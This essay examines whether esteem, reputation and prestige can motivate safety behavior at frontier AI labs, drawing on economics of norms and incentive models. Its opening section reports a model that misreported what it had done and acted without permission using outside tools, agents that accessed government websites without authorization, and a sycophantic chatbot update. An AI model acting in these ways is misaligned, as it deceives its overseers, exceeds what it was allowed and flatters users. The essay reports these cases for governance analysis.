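# Can Social Esteem and Professional Prestige Steer Safety Behavior at Frontier AI Labs?

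## What esteem and professional standing are, and what they would have to do at AI labs

Social esteem is the good opinion people form of someone based on what that person does. Professional prestige is high standing among people who do the same kind of work. Most people want both, and this desire can lead them to act well when no contract or law requires it. Whether it could do so at frontier labs is an open question in AI governance. These companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. People can misuse the models, and the models sometimes act in ways nobody authorized. Much of the work of preventing harm falls to the labs' own staff, while their employers compete to release models first.

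### A bad test result before a launch

In September 2026 OpenAI was days or weeks away from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better than the company's earlier models at writing and at finishing hard tasks without human help. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was also less truthful with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even where that might be unsafe. OpenAI's researchers raised concerns, and on September 28 the company called off the launch.

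OpenAI had plenty of reasons to go ahead. The model was more capable, the October date was close, and the company was used to shipping fast. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before. People who have spent months on a model presumably also want to see it used.

The reasons to hold back were just as mixed. Customers may drop a product that misreports its own actions. The company also faced political pressure. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had recently disclosed that its AI agents had accessed government websites without authorization, and that it had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Researchers who had seen the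 results and kept quiet would also have put their own standing at risk.

OpenAI had faced a similar choice in 2025 and made the opposite decision. Before it released an update to ChatGPT, some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. The formal evaluations looked good and users who tried the update liked it, so the company launched it. OpenAI later withdrew the update because the model was sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users too readily. In its account, *Expanding on sycophancy*, it called the launch "the wrong call". The testers in 2025 had only an impression to offer, while the researchers in 2026 had measurements, which are harder for a manager to dismiss whoever presents them. The different outcomes therefore don't show that safety staff gained standing between the two decisions.

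### Esteem, reputation, prestige and professional identity

Someone who "cares what people think" may want any of several different things, and the GPT-6.1 Astra decision helps to separate them. One researcher on the team, for example, might be the first to find the bad result.

**Esteem** is the good opinion that others form of someone's character from what that person does, and disesteem is the bad opinion. The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit describe a basic case in which one person acts, another sees it and forms a favorable or unfavorable attitude without deciding to, and the first person cares about that attitude for its own sake. In *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet* (2004), they point out that this can happen between strangers who will never meet again. Esteem motivates the researcher if she reports the result because she would hate her teammates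 to think her a coward, even if their opinion could never affect her pay or her next job.

**Reputation** here means a record that others consult when deciding whether to deal with someone. People and companies value it for the business or work it brings. Brennan and Pettit (2000) observe in *The Hidden Economy of Esteem* that reputation in the economist's sense is usually for achieving some result, such as meeting deadlines, while esteem is for being a certain sort of person. A company can sell its reputation along with its brand name. OpenAI would be protecting its reputation if it held the model back so that business customers kept trusting its products. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, expect a reputation for safety to help a lab attract customers and talented staff, which is a useful incentive but a commercial one. In practice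 reputation and esteem overlap, since a person whom others can recognize later keeps gaining esteem, or disesteem, for an old act.

**Prestige** is high standing in a group, given for achievements that the group admires, which need not have anything to do with safety. *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) explains it as deference that people give freely. On this account, humans evolved to identify and copy the most successful people around them, and to flatter them to stay close and learn more. So it matters a good deal whom people at a lab admire. If a lab's most admired researcher says that a result rules out a launch, others will probably agree. But juniors will copy the shipping of powerful models if that is how the researcher became admired.

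**Professional identity** is a person's sense of what a member of their occupation does and refuses to do. The researcher acts on it if she thinks that someone in her job simply does not approve a model with this result.

The differences are clearest if she could delete the result and be sure that nobody would ever find out. Neither reputation nor the esteem of others would then give her a reason to speak, since there would be nothing for anyone to judge, but her professional identity still might. This is one reason to separate professional identity from the other three, and it matters at labs because much of their staff's work is invisible to outsiders.

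### Four audiences

An audience here is the group whose opinion a person or company cares about. Lab staff have at least four.

- *Immediate colleagues* are few, but they see the work itself and can tell a serious test result from a trivial one.
- *Company leadership* sees summaries and decides on launches. Its opinion is hard to separate from pay and promotion, because the same people control both.
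- *The wider research field* includes academics and staff at rival labs. It sees papers, published test results and the models themselves.
- *The public* is by far the largest audience and the least able to judge technical evidence.

Brennan and Pettit say an audience's importance depends on its quality as well as its size. By quality they mean how attentive and discriminating the observers are and how much others esteem them. By that measure, a dozen respected colleagues could matter more to a researcher than a million newspaper readers.

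These audiences can admire opposite things. A team that has worked toward an October launch may resent the person who stops it, and the field may admire the lab that first reaches a new level of capability. The public, on the whole, would like the labs to slow down. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* cites a February 2026 Pew poll in which 63% of Americans said that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. The public's own preferences can also conflict. The people who tried OpenAI's 2025 update liked it, and someone who wants AI progress to slow can still want a more agreeable chatbot.

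Brennan and Pettit discuss writers, including George Eliot, who used a pseudonym to keep opposed audiences apart. A lab can separate its audiences without changing its name, since outsiders see its announcements but not its meetings. It can win public credit for caution while the employees who advance are the ones who ship products. This leaves room for safetywashing, which means presenting work or policies as safety gains when they do little to reduce risk.

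### What counts as safety behavior, and who can see it

Esteem can only attach to acts that some audience can observe, so the evidence has to concern acts and not attitudes. Safety behavior means observable acts that reduce risk at some cost to the actor. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, already included a willingness to delay a release and to abandon a research project that could not be made safe enough. A fuller list looks like this:

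| Safety behavior | Likely cost to the actor | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying or canceling a release | Revenue, and a lead over rivals | Usually nothing, unless the company or the press reveals that it had planned a launch |
| Limiting staff use of a new model | Slower research | Nothing, unless the company announces it |
| Publishing test results | Embarrassment, and help to rivals | The published results, but not the omitted ones |
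| Reporting an incident | Embarrassment and legal exposure | The report, if it is public |
| Admitting outside evaluators | Loss of secrecy and control | Whatever the evaluators may publish |
| Giving staff and computing power to safety research | Less of both for new capabilities | Papers, but rarely budgets |
| Raising a concern inside the company | Friction with colleagues, perhaps a career | Almost nothing |
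| Refusing a task or resigning | Income and future work | The resignation, and the reason if the person gives one |

Most of the acts in the table that outsiders can see are the company's, and the company chooses when to disclose them. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed a model's release by six weeks, limited its own employees' use of the model, and gave outside evaluators access much like an employee's. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the public learned of the delay and the limits from an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI also published a safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model resists attempts to get around its safeguards better than earlier models did. Readers can check what such a document says, but they can't see what a less flattering draft contained.

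Labs sometimes have good reasons not to publish safety work. A lab may withhold a safety method because it would also help competitors build better models, or because attackers could learn from it how to defeat the safeguard. Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and warned that the count leaves out unpublished work. Such work would tend to earn little public esteem, however valuable it was. The same is true of raising a concern in a meeting. Only the researcher's colleagues and managers can think better of her for it, and it is their launch she is delaying.

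### Law and competition in late 2026

Formal incentives are pay, equity, contracts, laws, fines and liability. Askell and colleagues argued in 2019 that the usual formal incentives were weaker for AI than for most products. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, so they cannot pay more for a safer one. Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product, and a company has little financial reason to prevent harm that it does not pay for.

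The law has since grown stronger, at least in Europe. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that since August 2 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the United States, much depends on lawsuits that the courts have yet to decide. California sued OpenAI in November over safeguards the state calls inadequate (*California sues OpenAI*, Los Angeles Times, 2026), and a group of nonprofits sued five AI developers the same month. Federal law did not require a lab to pause when a model looked dangerous; CyberScoop reported that Amodei asked for new legislation that would let a federal center decide when a pause is warranted.

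Competition, meanwhile, rewards speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by the political economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of getting to AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe but slows the firm down. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry as a whole shifts toward speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

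Once the number of firms passes a certain point, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. According to the summary by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

Some made-up numbers show how this can be rational. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 60% with five equal firms racing and 58% with four. With five firms, even one certain to win would expect 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20. A firm that joins as one of five has a one-in-five chance of the prize if there is no catastrophe, so it expects 0.2 × 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −52. It joins because it would expect −58 if it stayed out.

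On those numbers, the respect gained by staying out would change the decision only if it were worth more than 6 to the leaders who make it. That is less than the size of the prize suggests. Esteem might also make a firm's commitment to go slower more credible. In the model, a firm can gain from such a commitment because its rivals respond by slowing down too. Rivals have somewhat more reason to believe a public promise if breaking it would disgrace the firm's leaders in front of people whose opinion those leaders value.

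It is less certain how far we can rely on the model, because its result about the number of firms depends on how the race is set up. In an earlier model by one of the same authors, Polborn (2025), the danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. In that model, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last. If real labs are like that, esteem would do little good unless it changed the behavior of the most reckless lab, not just the cautious ones.

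### Three questions for the evidence

With so many motives in play, an admirable act proves little about esteem. Three questions help to sort the evidence.

1. Did behavior change? A pledge or a new policy is not enough. There has to be an act, and some idea of what would have happened otherwise.
2. What did it cost the actor? People will do cheap things for a little approval, or for no reason at all. Giving up a launch date or a salary is harder to explain away.
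3. Could money, law or fear of dismissal explain it? This includes money that comes through reputation, and laws that a company expects but does not yet face.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra passes the first test, since a planned launch did not take place. How much the company gave up is harder to judge. Zeff wrote that it had scrapped the release to work on the safety of later models, while Beaumont called it a delay, and the company already had three other new models out that month. The case provides almost no evidence about esteem, the subject of the third question. A model that misreports its actions is bad for business, and the company was under political pressure that week. The researchers who raised the concerns may have cared deeply about their colleagues' respect, but OpenAI was also presumably paying them to find such problems.

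Esteem may still have played a part, since people usually act from several motives at once, but cases like this one cannot show how large that part was. Better evidence comes from experiments that assign recognition at random, and from cases in which someone spoke up even though pay, law and job security all favored keeping quiet.

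## How esteem can enforce a norm, and why companies are harder to reach than people

A norm is a pattern of behavior that people in a group follow partly because they think it is right and disapprove of anyone who doesn't. "Nobody launches a model while a serious test result is unexplained" could be a norm at a frontier lab. For esteem to enforce it, colleagues would have to notice breaches and think less of the people responsible, and those people would have to care about that disapproval. Economists and philosophers have worked out in some detail when this can happen, mostly using everyday examples such as littering.

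### Who pays to police a norm?

Suppose everyone on a street wants it clean, but each person finds it easier to drop litter and rely on the others to be tidy. To enforce a norm against littering, someone has to watch the neighbors and tell them off, which is unpleasant work that benefits the whole street. People who won't carry their litter home for the common good are unlikely to confront a neighbor for it. As Brennan and Pettit recount, a generation of social theorists concluded that norms cannot solve free-rider problems, because enforcing a norm is itself a free-rider problem. Similarly, a researcher at a lab who confronts a colleague for hiding a test result bears all the awkwardness, while everyone shares the benefit.

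Brennan and Pettit reply that enforcement need not burden the enforcers. If people mind being judged even in silence, and can often tell when others have seen what they did, then neighbors who would have been at the window anyway punish a litterer just by being there.

*Norms in Law and Economics* (McAdams and Rasmusen, 2005) distinguishes esteem from praise, which is only the expression of esteem. People respond to what they believe others think, whether or not anyone expresses it. Esteem therefore takes little effort to supply, but people can also respond to opinions nobody holds. A researcher may keep quiet about a bad result because she wrongly believes her colleagues would despise her for raising it.

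Esteem reduces the free-rider problem but does not eliminate it. Judging others may take no effort, but Brennan and Pettit themselves observe that people also choose whose work to attend to and whether to tell others what they think of it. At a lab, reading a long test report takes hours, and telling outsiders that a colleague hid something could end a career. Even when giving esteem takes no effort and carries no risk, *The Esteem Theory of Norms* (Cowen 2002) finds that people will generally enforce norms less than would be best for the group.

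### From honoring a few to shaming the rest

People can give esteem without giving anything up, but others still have to work for it. Brennan and Pettit argue that this is because people judge one another against the average of some group. A dog owner who doesn't clean up after the dog attracts a lot of disesteem if most owners do. Someone who clears rubbish from the pavement outside their garden fence stands out as admirable because hardly anyone does it. Esteem is scarce because it gets harder to earn as more people try, since their efforts raise the average.

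People can therefore be moved to follow a norm by the hope of admiration or the fear of shame. *Corporations in the Economy of Esteem* (Frank and Pettit, 2018) illustrates both with recycling. The few households that recycled early on could expect admiration, which encouraged others to copy them. As recycling became common, it stopped being admirable, and the movement might have stalled. But by then households that didn't recycle looked bad, so people kept recycling to avoid shame. Frank and Pettit call the example somewhat speculative. Governments were also making recycling easier, so convenience may explain much of the change.

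The legal scholar Richard McAdams gives a more general account of this process in *The Origin, Development, and Regulation of Norms* (1997). He argues that the desire for others' respect, though often very weak compared with material incentives, can still produce a powerful norm because some people compete to be heroic and others struggle to avoid looking deviant. For a norm to arise this way, most people must approve or disapprove of the behavior, there must be some risk of detection, and people must broadly know both of these things.

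Esteem can enforce bad norms just as it can enforce good ones. McAdams notes that norms can reduce social welfare, and if everyone at a lab admires fast shipping, esteem could enforce speed in the same way it could enforce caution.

Frontier labs also form a very small group, which makes the average unstable. If one of four labs stopped publishing its test results, the other three would face noticeably less shame for doing the same. Labs can also argue about how they should be compared. Brennan and Pettit describe academics who press for whichever measure flatters them, or compare themselves with whichever colleagues make them look best. A lab can likewise compare its safety work with that of its least careful rival.

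### Does behavior designed to impress still impress?

The social theorist Jon Elster objected that "nothing is so unimpressive as behavior designed to impress." If colleagues think a researcher reported a bad result to look principled, they learn little about her principles, since she might have kept quiet if no one had been watching.

Brennan and Pettit point out that the objection does not apply to skill. A pianist who is showing off may seem vain, but nobody doubts that he plays well. This gives capabilities work an advantage at a lab, because building a better model is impressive whatever the builder's motives, while restraint has to look sincere to impress anyone. Some safety work shares this advantage, since someone who finds a dangerous flaw that everyone else missed has shown skill even if she wanted applause.

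For behavior that is supposed to show virtue, Frank and Pettit offer three replies.

People tend to attribute what others do to their character, even when the situation explains it just as well. So colleagues who see honest behavior will usually assume the person is honest. Frank and Pettit are not fully satisfied with this, because it makes esteem depend on fooling people.

Deception also works less well on people who know each other. In a 1993 experiment by Frank and two colleagues, near strangers talked for thirty minutes and then predicted who would cooperate in a game that rewarded cheating. Predictions of cooperation were right 80.7% of the time, against 73.7% for random guessing. Predictions of cheating were right 56.8% of the time, against 26.3% for random guessing. If half an hour helps that much, colleagues of several years should be harder to fool, and they are also best placed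 to judge a researcher's work.

People who want esteem would do well to keep that desire in the background. Working out case by case whether honesty will benefit them is tiring, and others are likely to notice. It is better for them to be honest by habit and reconsider only when honesty looks unusually harmful to their interests, or, as Frank and Pettit put it, when "the red lights go on".

This is persuasive for everyday conduct, such as writing up test results accurately. It is much less reassuring for a major launch, when everyone knows they have a lot to lose by being honest. Frank and Pettit see another gap, which is that if saving effort were the only reason to behave well, people would cheat as soon as someone told them they wouldn't be caught. They imagine a man who drives 45 minutes through traffic to dispose of a gallon of pesticide properly. Many such people would be offended if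 someone suggested pouring it down the drain, so something more than saved effort must be motivating them.

**Habituation.** People may follow a norm out of habit. On an old view associated with Aristotle, people who act virtuously for long enough become virtuous. Esteem then affects their behavior only when they stray from the norm.

Frank and Pettit accept that how often this happens is an empirical question, and their own evidence is mixed. In one study, more than half of the people who found wallets on a New York sidewalk mailed them back with the cash. In another, of New York public washrooms, only about 35% of women washed their hands when alone, against nearly 80% when someone else was present. In *Self-esteem and social esteem*, Brennan, Pettit's longtime co-author, doubts that the wish to deserve esteem generally outweighs the wish to receive it, because the evidence suggests that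 secrecy and the type of audience matter a great deal.

Together, the replies show that seeking esteem is not necessarily self-defeating. They are weaker support for trusting people to behave well when the stakes are high and nobody is watching, as is the case for some decisions at a lab.

### Two conditions, and a lab's internal decisions

Frank and Pettit call esteem the "intangible hand", alongside the invisible hand of the market and the iron hand of the law. They argue that it works best under two conditions. The first is that people share a belief that everyone benefits if each person keeps to the standard. The second is that people believe others are likely enough to notice a breach and think badly of it, or to notice compliance and think well of it.

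How likely others must be to notice a breach depends on how tempting it is. Suppose a breach is worth *B* to the person considering it, others would notice it with probability *p*, and their disesteem would hurt as much as losing *D*. Disesteem alone deters the breach only if *p* × *D* is greater than *B*. If colleagues would notice one breach in ten, their disesteem has to hurt more than ten times as much as the breach is worth. Self-esteem helps because the person would think less of themselves even if nobody noticed. If that would hurt as much as losing *S*, the breach is deterred only if *p* × *D* + *S* is greater than *B*.

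How well a lab meets the condition of shared belief depends on the standard. Almost everyone at a lab would presumably agree that nobody should falsify a test result, but delaying a launch until a result is understood is more contentious. A manager can sincerely believe that the delay makes the world less safe because it lets a less careful rival get ahead. Colleagues who share that belief won't think worse of the manager for launching, and may think worse of the researcher who objects.

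Visibility varies just as much. OpenAI's staff could examine the measurements of GPT-6.1 Astra's untruthfulness. There is much less to see when someone decides not to run a test, chooses an easier one, or softens a summary on its way to senior management. An honest mistake and a careless one can also look the same afterwards. Esteem should therefore be strongest where a lab already writes down its standards and results, and weakest where someone can quietly avoid creating a record.

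### Why the market doesn't protect strangers

Frank and Pettit think organizations, and not only individuals, can have something like a virtue. Medieval monasteries under the Rule of St Benedict had to take in travelers, and a monastery could be reliably hospitable even if some of its monks resented the guests. It might have changed the rule if people had ridiculed it for its hospitality, in which case esteem was helping to keep the rule in place.

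Frank and Pettit argue that a company's reputation with its customers mostly won't enforce norms the way esteem does among people. Customers can be relied on to care about price and quality, so a company has a commercial reason to be known for both. But they have less reason to care whether the company pays its taxes or pollutes somebody else's river.

Studies of share prices support this. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied penalties that British regulators announced between 2001 and January 2011. The regulators normally kept an investigation secret until they had settled the penalty, so investors learned of both at the same time. When a company had harmed customers or investors, its market value fell by far more than the fine. Across the sample, the reputational loss averaged nearly nine times the fine. When the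 company had harmed third parties, such as through money laundering, the share price did not react.

Pollution follows the same pattern. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that American companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so damage to their reputations can explain little of the loss. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average.

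This weakens the case for relying on reputation to make labs safe, since the victims of a misused model may never have dealt with the company that built it. But the studies measure what investors expect to lose, and an executive can feel ashamed of something that doesn't affect the share price.

Frank and Pettit cite the clothing company Patagonia as an exception to the rule about customers. It charged more to cover the cost of environmentally friendly products and stayed profitable. They put more weight on employees. In a large sample of recent college graduates, those in the jobs ranked highest for social responsibility earned less than half as much as those in the lowest-ranked jobs. If people accept lower pay for work they respect, a responsible company can recover some of what its conduct costs.

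A gap that large probably has other causes too, because people who choose charities over banks may differ in their skills and in what else they want from a job. For a company, cheaper recruitment is a financial incentive, so employees' wish to respect their own work would influence a lab largely by changing how much it pays in wages.

### When a breach looks like loyalty

Frank and Pettit argue that a company will keep to a costly standard only if its board adopts the standard and its executives apply it without reconsidering it each time. Boards are reluctant to do their part because they usually see their job as maximizing shareholder value within the law.

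Someone who breaks a rule for personal gain looks selfish, but an executive who argues for breaking the same rule can claim to be acting for the company and so escape much of the shame. The proposal may even win esteem, because it shows colleagues the executive's commitment to the one interest they all share. David Hume noticed this in politics in the eighteenth century. He wrote that "Honour is a great check upon mankind," but that it weakens when people act as a party, because someone who serves the party can count on its approval and soon learns "to despise the clamours of his adversaries."

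The temptation may be stronger at a lab whose staff believe its success is good for the world. An executive who pushes for a risky launch there can claim loyalty to humanity as well as to the company, and staff can easily dismiss outside critics as people who don't understand the mission.

In the discussion published with Frank and Pettit's chapter, other scholars doubted that esteem reliably follows virtue. One noted that people too easily admire the rich and powerful, and another noted that large companies can win esteem with false stories about the good they do.

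### Four remedies

Frank and Pettit suggest four ways to make executives keep to a standard. None is specific to AI, and each depends on something a lab may not have.

The most ambitious approach is to turn executives into professionals who would be ashamed even to propose a breach. Judges don't normally consider whether to take a bribe, and auditors know that falsifying accounts could end their careers. This approach requires a standard that the whole occupation accepts, and colleagues elsewhere whose good opinion matters more to executives than their employer's. Breaches must also come to light often enough for people to see what happens to those who commit them.

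A quicker option is to bring in outsiders. Frank and Pettit cite research on three-judge panels in American federal appeals courts, where a single judge appointed by the other party made rulings considerably less partisan. They think the majority behaved better in front of someone who didn't share its loyalties, although the lone judge could also have persuaded the others with good arguments. A lab would have to admit outsiders, such as independent evaluators, to the meetings where it makes decisions. They would need enough expertise to follow the discussion and enough independence not to want the company's approval.

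The company could instead publish its deliberations after five to ten years, which would protect commercial secrets while reminding executives that others will eventually read what they said. The US Federal Reserve already releases transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after five years. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) studied how its policymakers responded to a 1993 change in transparency and found evidence of both more discipline and more conformity, with discipline apparently the stronger effect.

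Calomiris (2020) is more worried about conformity, and describes participants settling potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. The Fed's Washington-based governors dissented 208 times between 1957 and 2013, but only four of those dissents came after 1993. Transparency can't be the whole explanation, because the presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks sat in the same meetings and dissented 72 times after 1993. Still, a lab that adopted this remedy would have to keep the real discussion from moving to a private call. With a five-year delay, a dangerous model could also do its harm well before anyone read the transcript.

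The last remedy is a public commitment so prominent that breaking it would be a disaster for the company. It has to be specific enough for outsiders to recognize a breach, and they need a way to discover one. Frank and Pettit acknowledge that Volkswagen's executives acted against the company's public environmental commitments anyway. A leader who plainly believes in the commitment may help. When an activist shareholder told Apple to drop any social programs that reduced profits, its chief executive, Tim Cook, replied that he didn't consider "the bloody ROI", or return on investment, when making devices accessible to blind people. But Apple could easily afford this, and critics have attacked its efforts to minimize its taxes.

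Such a commitment gets much of its force from the fear of losing business, so it relies on reputation as well as esteem. But it does address the problem Hume identified, because an executive cannot present a breach as loyalty when it could ruin the company. The colleague who objects is then the one protecting the firm.

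## What pay and publicity do to the esteem a good act earns

A lab that wanted its researchers to report more bad test results could pay them for each report or praise them in front of the whole company, but neither is certain to help. People esteem an act for what it shows about someone's character, and a cash bonus gives the researcher a second reason to act. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) uses a mathematical model to work out the consequences. Its examples include giving blood, voting and volunteering, but the reasoning applies to any act that burdens one person and mostly benefits others.

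### What a person weighs up

Each person chooses an amount *a* of some good act, such as hours spent investigating a suspicious test result. In simplified notation, the rest of the model is:

- *C*(*a*), the cost of the act in time and effort
- *v*, how much the person values doing good for its own sake (their public spirit)
- *y*, the money they receive for each unit of the act
- *m*, how much they value money (their greed)
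- E(*v* | *a*, *y*) and E(*m* | *a*, *y*), observers' best estimates of *v* and *m* once they have seen the act and know the reward
- *s*, how much the person wants to look public-spirited
- *g*, how much they want to avoid looking greedy
- *x*, the visibility of the act, meaning how likely others are to notice it, how many hear of it and how long they remember it

The person chooses *a* to make this as large as possible:

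(v + my)a − C(a) + x(s × E(v | a, y) − g × E(m | a, y))

The last part is image motivation, which comes from how the act will look to others or to the person doing it. People can judge themselves by their past acts because they remember what they did better than why they did it. A researcher who took a bonus for speaking up may wonder years later whether she would have done it for nothing. The same equation covers this effect on her self-image.

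### Why a reward weakens the signal

Suppose the cost is ka²/2, where *k* sets how quickly extra effort becomes tiring. Suppose also that *v* and *m* each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) across the population, with variances *V* and *M*, and that knowing one tells you nothing about the other. Leave visibility at 1 for now. The person keeps going until one more unit costs as much as it brings in:

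ka = v + my + r

Here *r* is the improvement in image from one more unit. Observers can work out the sum *v* + *my* from what the person did, but they can't see how much comes from each term. A researcher who spent all weekend on a test result may care a lot about safety, or she may have wanted the bonus.

With no reward the sum is just *v*, so the act reveals her public spirit exactly. With a reward, observers have to split the credit. When the sum is one unit higher than they expected, they raise their estimate of *v* by ρ and their estimate of *m* by χ:

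ρ = V/(V + y²M)  and  χ = yM/(V + y²M)

The larger the reward, the smaller ρ becomes. One more unit of the act raises the sum by *k*, so *r* is k(sρ − gχ), and substituting this into the earlier equation gives the person's choice:

a = (v + my)/k + sρ − gχ

Money therefore encourages the act through *my* but makes it less flattering through ρ and χ. If the second effect is stronger, the result is crowding out, in which people become less willing to do good because the reward makes their motive look selfish.

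### Paying more and getting less

Some made-up numbers show how large the fall can be. Let *k* and both variances be 1, average public spirit 1, average greed 0.5, *s* 2 and *g* 1. Average effort is then:

1 + 0.5y + 2/(1 + y²) − y/(1 + y²)

| Reward (y) | Effort from public spirit and pay | Added by the wish to look public-spirited | Lost to the fear of looking greedy | Average effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
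| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 2.88 |

Effort falls to a minimum of about 1.9 when the reward is near 1.4, and it doesn't return to its unpaid level of 3 until the reward reaches about 4.2. An employer offering a reward between those two amounts would get less effort than if it paid nothing.

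The average change combines increases and decreases. Introducing a reward of 1 changes each person's effort by m − 1.5, where m is how much they value money, so the 16% who value it at more than 1.5 do more and the other 84% do less.

If nobody minded looking greedy and *s* were below about 0.77 instead of 2, every increase in the reward would increase effort. The normal distribution also implies that some people place a negative value on money, which is absurd, and Bénabou and Tirole treat the equations as local approximations.

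They also argue that the relevant reward is what remains after the person's losses, and this point matters more for labs. Payment can backfire once it makes a good act profitable. Suppose, using the numbers above, that each unit of the act costs a researcher 1 in lost bonus. Average effort is then 2. If the lab makes up the loss exactly, effort rises to 3, and if it pays another 1 on top, effort drops back to 2. This suggests that a lab can safely protect people's pay when they hold up a launch, but should be more careful about offering a bounty for doing so.

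Turning the bonus down may not repair the researcher's image. People who don't care how they look will take the money, so refusing it can make her look like someone who cares a great deal about appearances.

### Publicity has diminishing returns

Praise costs little money and can't make anyone look greedy for cash. But some people care much more than others about looking good, and observers can't see how much each person cares either, so they become suspicious of good deeds done in front of a large audience. If everyone cared equally about their image, and observers knew it, doubling the visibility of an act would double the effort people made for esteem. Elster's objection that behavior designed to impress is unimpressive is therefore partly right, and the model can be used to estimate roughly how much it matters.

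In one case, there is no reward and no concern about looking greedy, and *k*, the average *s*, and the variances of *v* and *s* are all 1. An extra unit of effort then raises observers' estimate of someone's public spirit by half a unit at a visibility of 2, a fifth at 10, and a tenth at 30. The effort people make for esteem is visibility times that fraction, so it is 1, 2, and 3 at those three visibilities. Doubling this effort took five times the visibility, and tripling it took fifteen times.

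More publicity still helps in this case, but each increase helps less than the last. Publicity can do harm when the act also carries a large reward. At a reward of 3 in the table, people's fear of looking greedy outweighs their wish to look public-spirited, so a bigger audience would make them do less.

Publicity also makes it harder to learn what people really think. In *Image versus Information*, Ali and Bénabou (2020) model a leader who sets policy after observing how people behave. In their model, making individuals more visible reduces free riding but also makes their behavior a poorer guide to what they value. If a lab's staff voted by show of hands to delay a launch, its chief executive couldn't tell how many were worried and how many wanted to look responsible. Ali and Bénabou find that privacy should generally be greater in a fast-changing society. Opinions about AI risk probably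 change fast enough for this to apply, which is an argument for asking staff anonymously.

### When honor matters more, and when stigma does

Many choices at a lab are yes or no, such as whether to report an incident. For these choices, Bénabou and Tirole ignore differences in greed and assume that people act if their public spirit is above some cutoff. Observers judge each person by whether they acted. Honor is how far the average public spirit of those who act lies above the population's average, and stigma is how far the average of those who don't act lies below it. Someone who acts gains the honor and avoids the stigma, so the reputational incentive to act depends on the gap between the two groups' averages.

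As in Frank and Pettit's recycling example, honor fades and stigma grows as more people act. In the model this is because the newcomers are less public-spirited than those who were already acting, and the remaining holdouts are a worse and worse group to belong to. Which changes faster depends on the population. Let public spirit run from 0 to 1:

- If most people are near the top, with a few bad apples, the gap grows from 1/3 when almost nobody acts to 2/3 when almost everyone does. Stigma dominates.
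- If most people are near the bottom, with a few saints, the gap shrinks from 2/3 to 1/3. Honor dominates.

Serious crime is an example of the stigma case, since few people admire someone for having no criminal record, while risking one's life for a stranger is an example of the honor case. In slides on the paper, Bénabou and Tirole call good acts "respectable" in the stigma case and "admirable" in the honor case.

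When stigma dominates, the same people can settle into either everyone acting or nobody acting. In the population with a few bad apples, suppose each person values the gap at nine times its size and acts only if the total benefit exceeds 5. If nobody acts, even the most public-spirited person would get only 1 + 9 × 1/3 = 4 from going first, so nobody starts. If everyone acts, even the least public-spirited person would lose 0 + 9 × 2/3 = 6 by stopping, so nobody stops. Two labs with similar staff and identical pay could therefore differ in whether people report incidents.

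Excuses make the good norm harder to establish. If a researcher can plausibly claim that she never saw a test result, her silence isn't very shameful, because observers can't tell whether she missed the result or ignored it. A lab could remove that excuse by recording who received each report.

Whether stigma or honor dominates also affects how well money and law work as incentives. A fine for failing to act gets more people to act. When stigma dominates, this makes the remaining holdouts look worse, so social pressure reinforces the fine. When honor dominates, the act becomes less special as more people do it, which cancels part of the incentive. Bénabou and Tirole use this to qualify Brennan and Pettit's case for relying more on praise and shame and less on fines. They think esteem can adequately replace material incentives for heroism and great inventions, but not for conduct that people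 mainly avoid out of shame.

At a lab, reporting test results honestly is presumably respectable, and resigning over a dangerous launch is admirable. Penalties for false reporting should therefore strengthen colleagues' disapproval of it, whereas a cash prize for resigning on principle would reduce the esteem it earns.

### Rewarding what is easy to measure

Besides changing the esteem for an act, rewards draw people away from other work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

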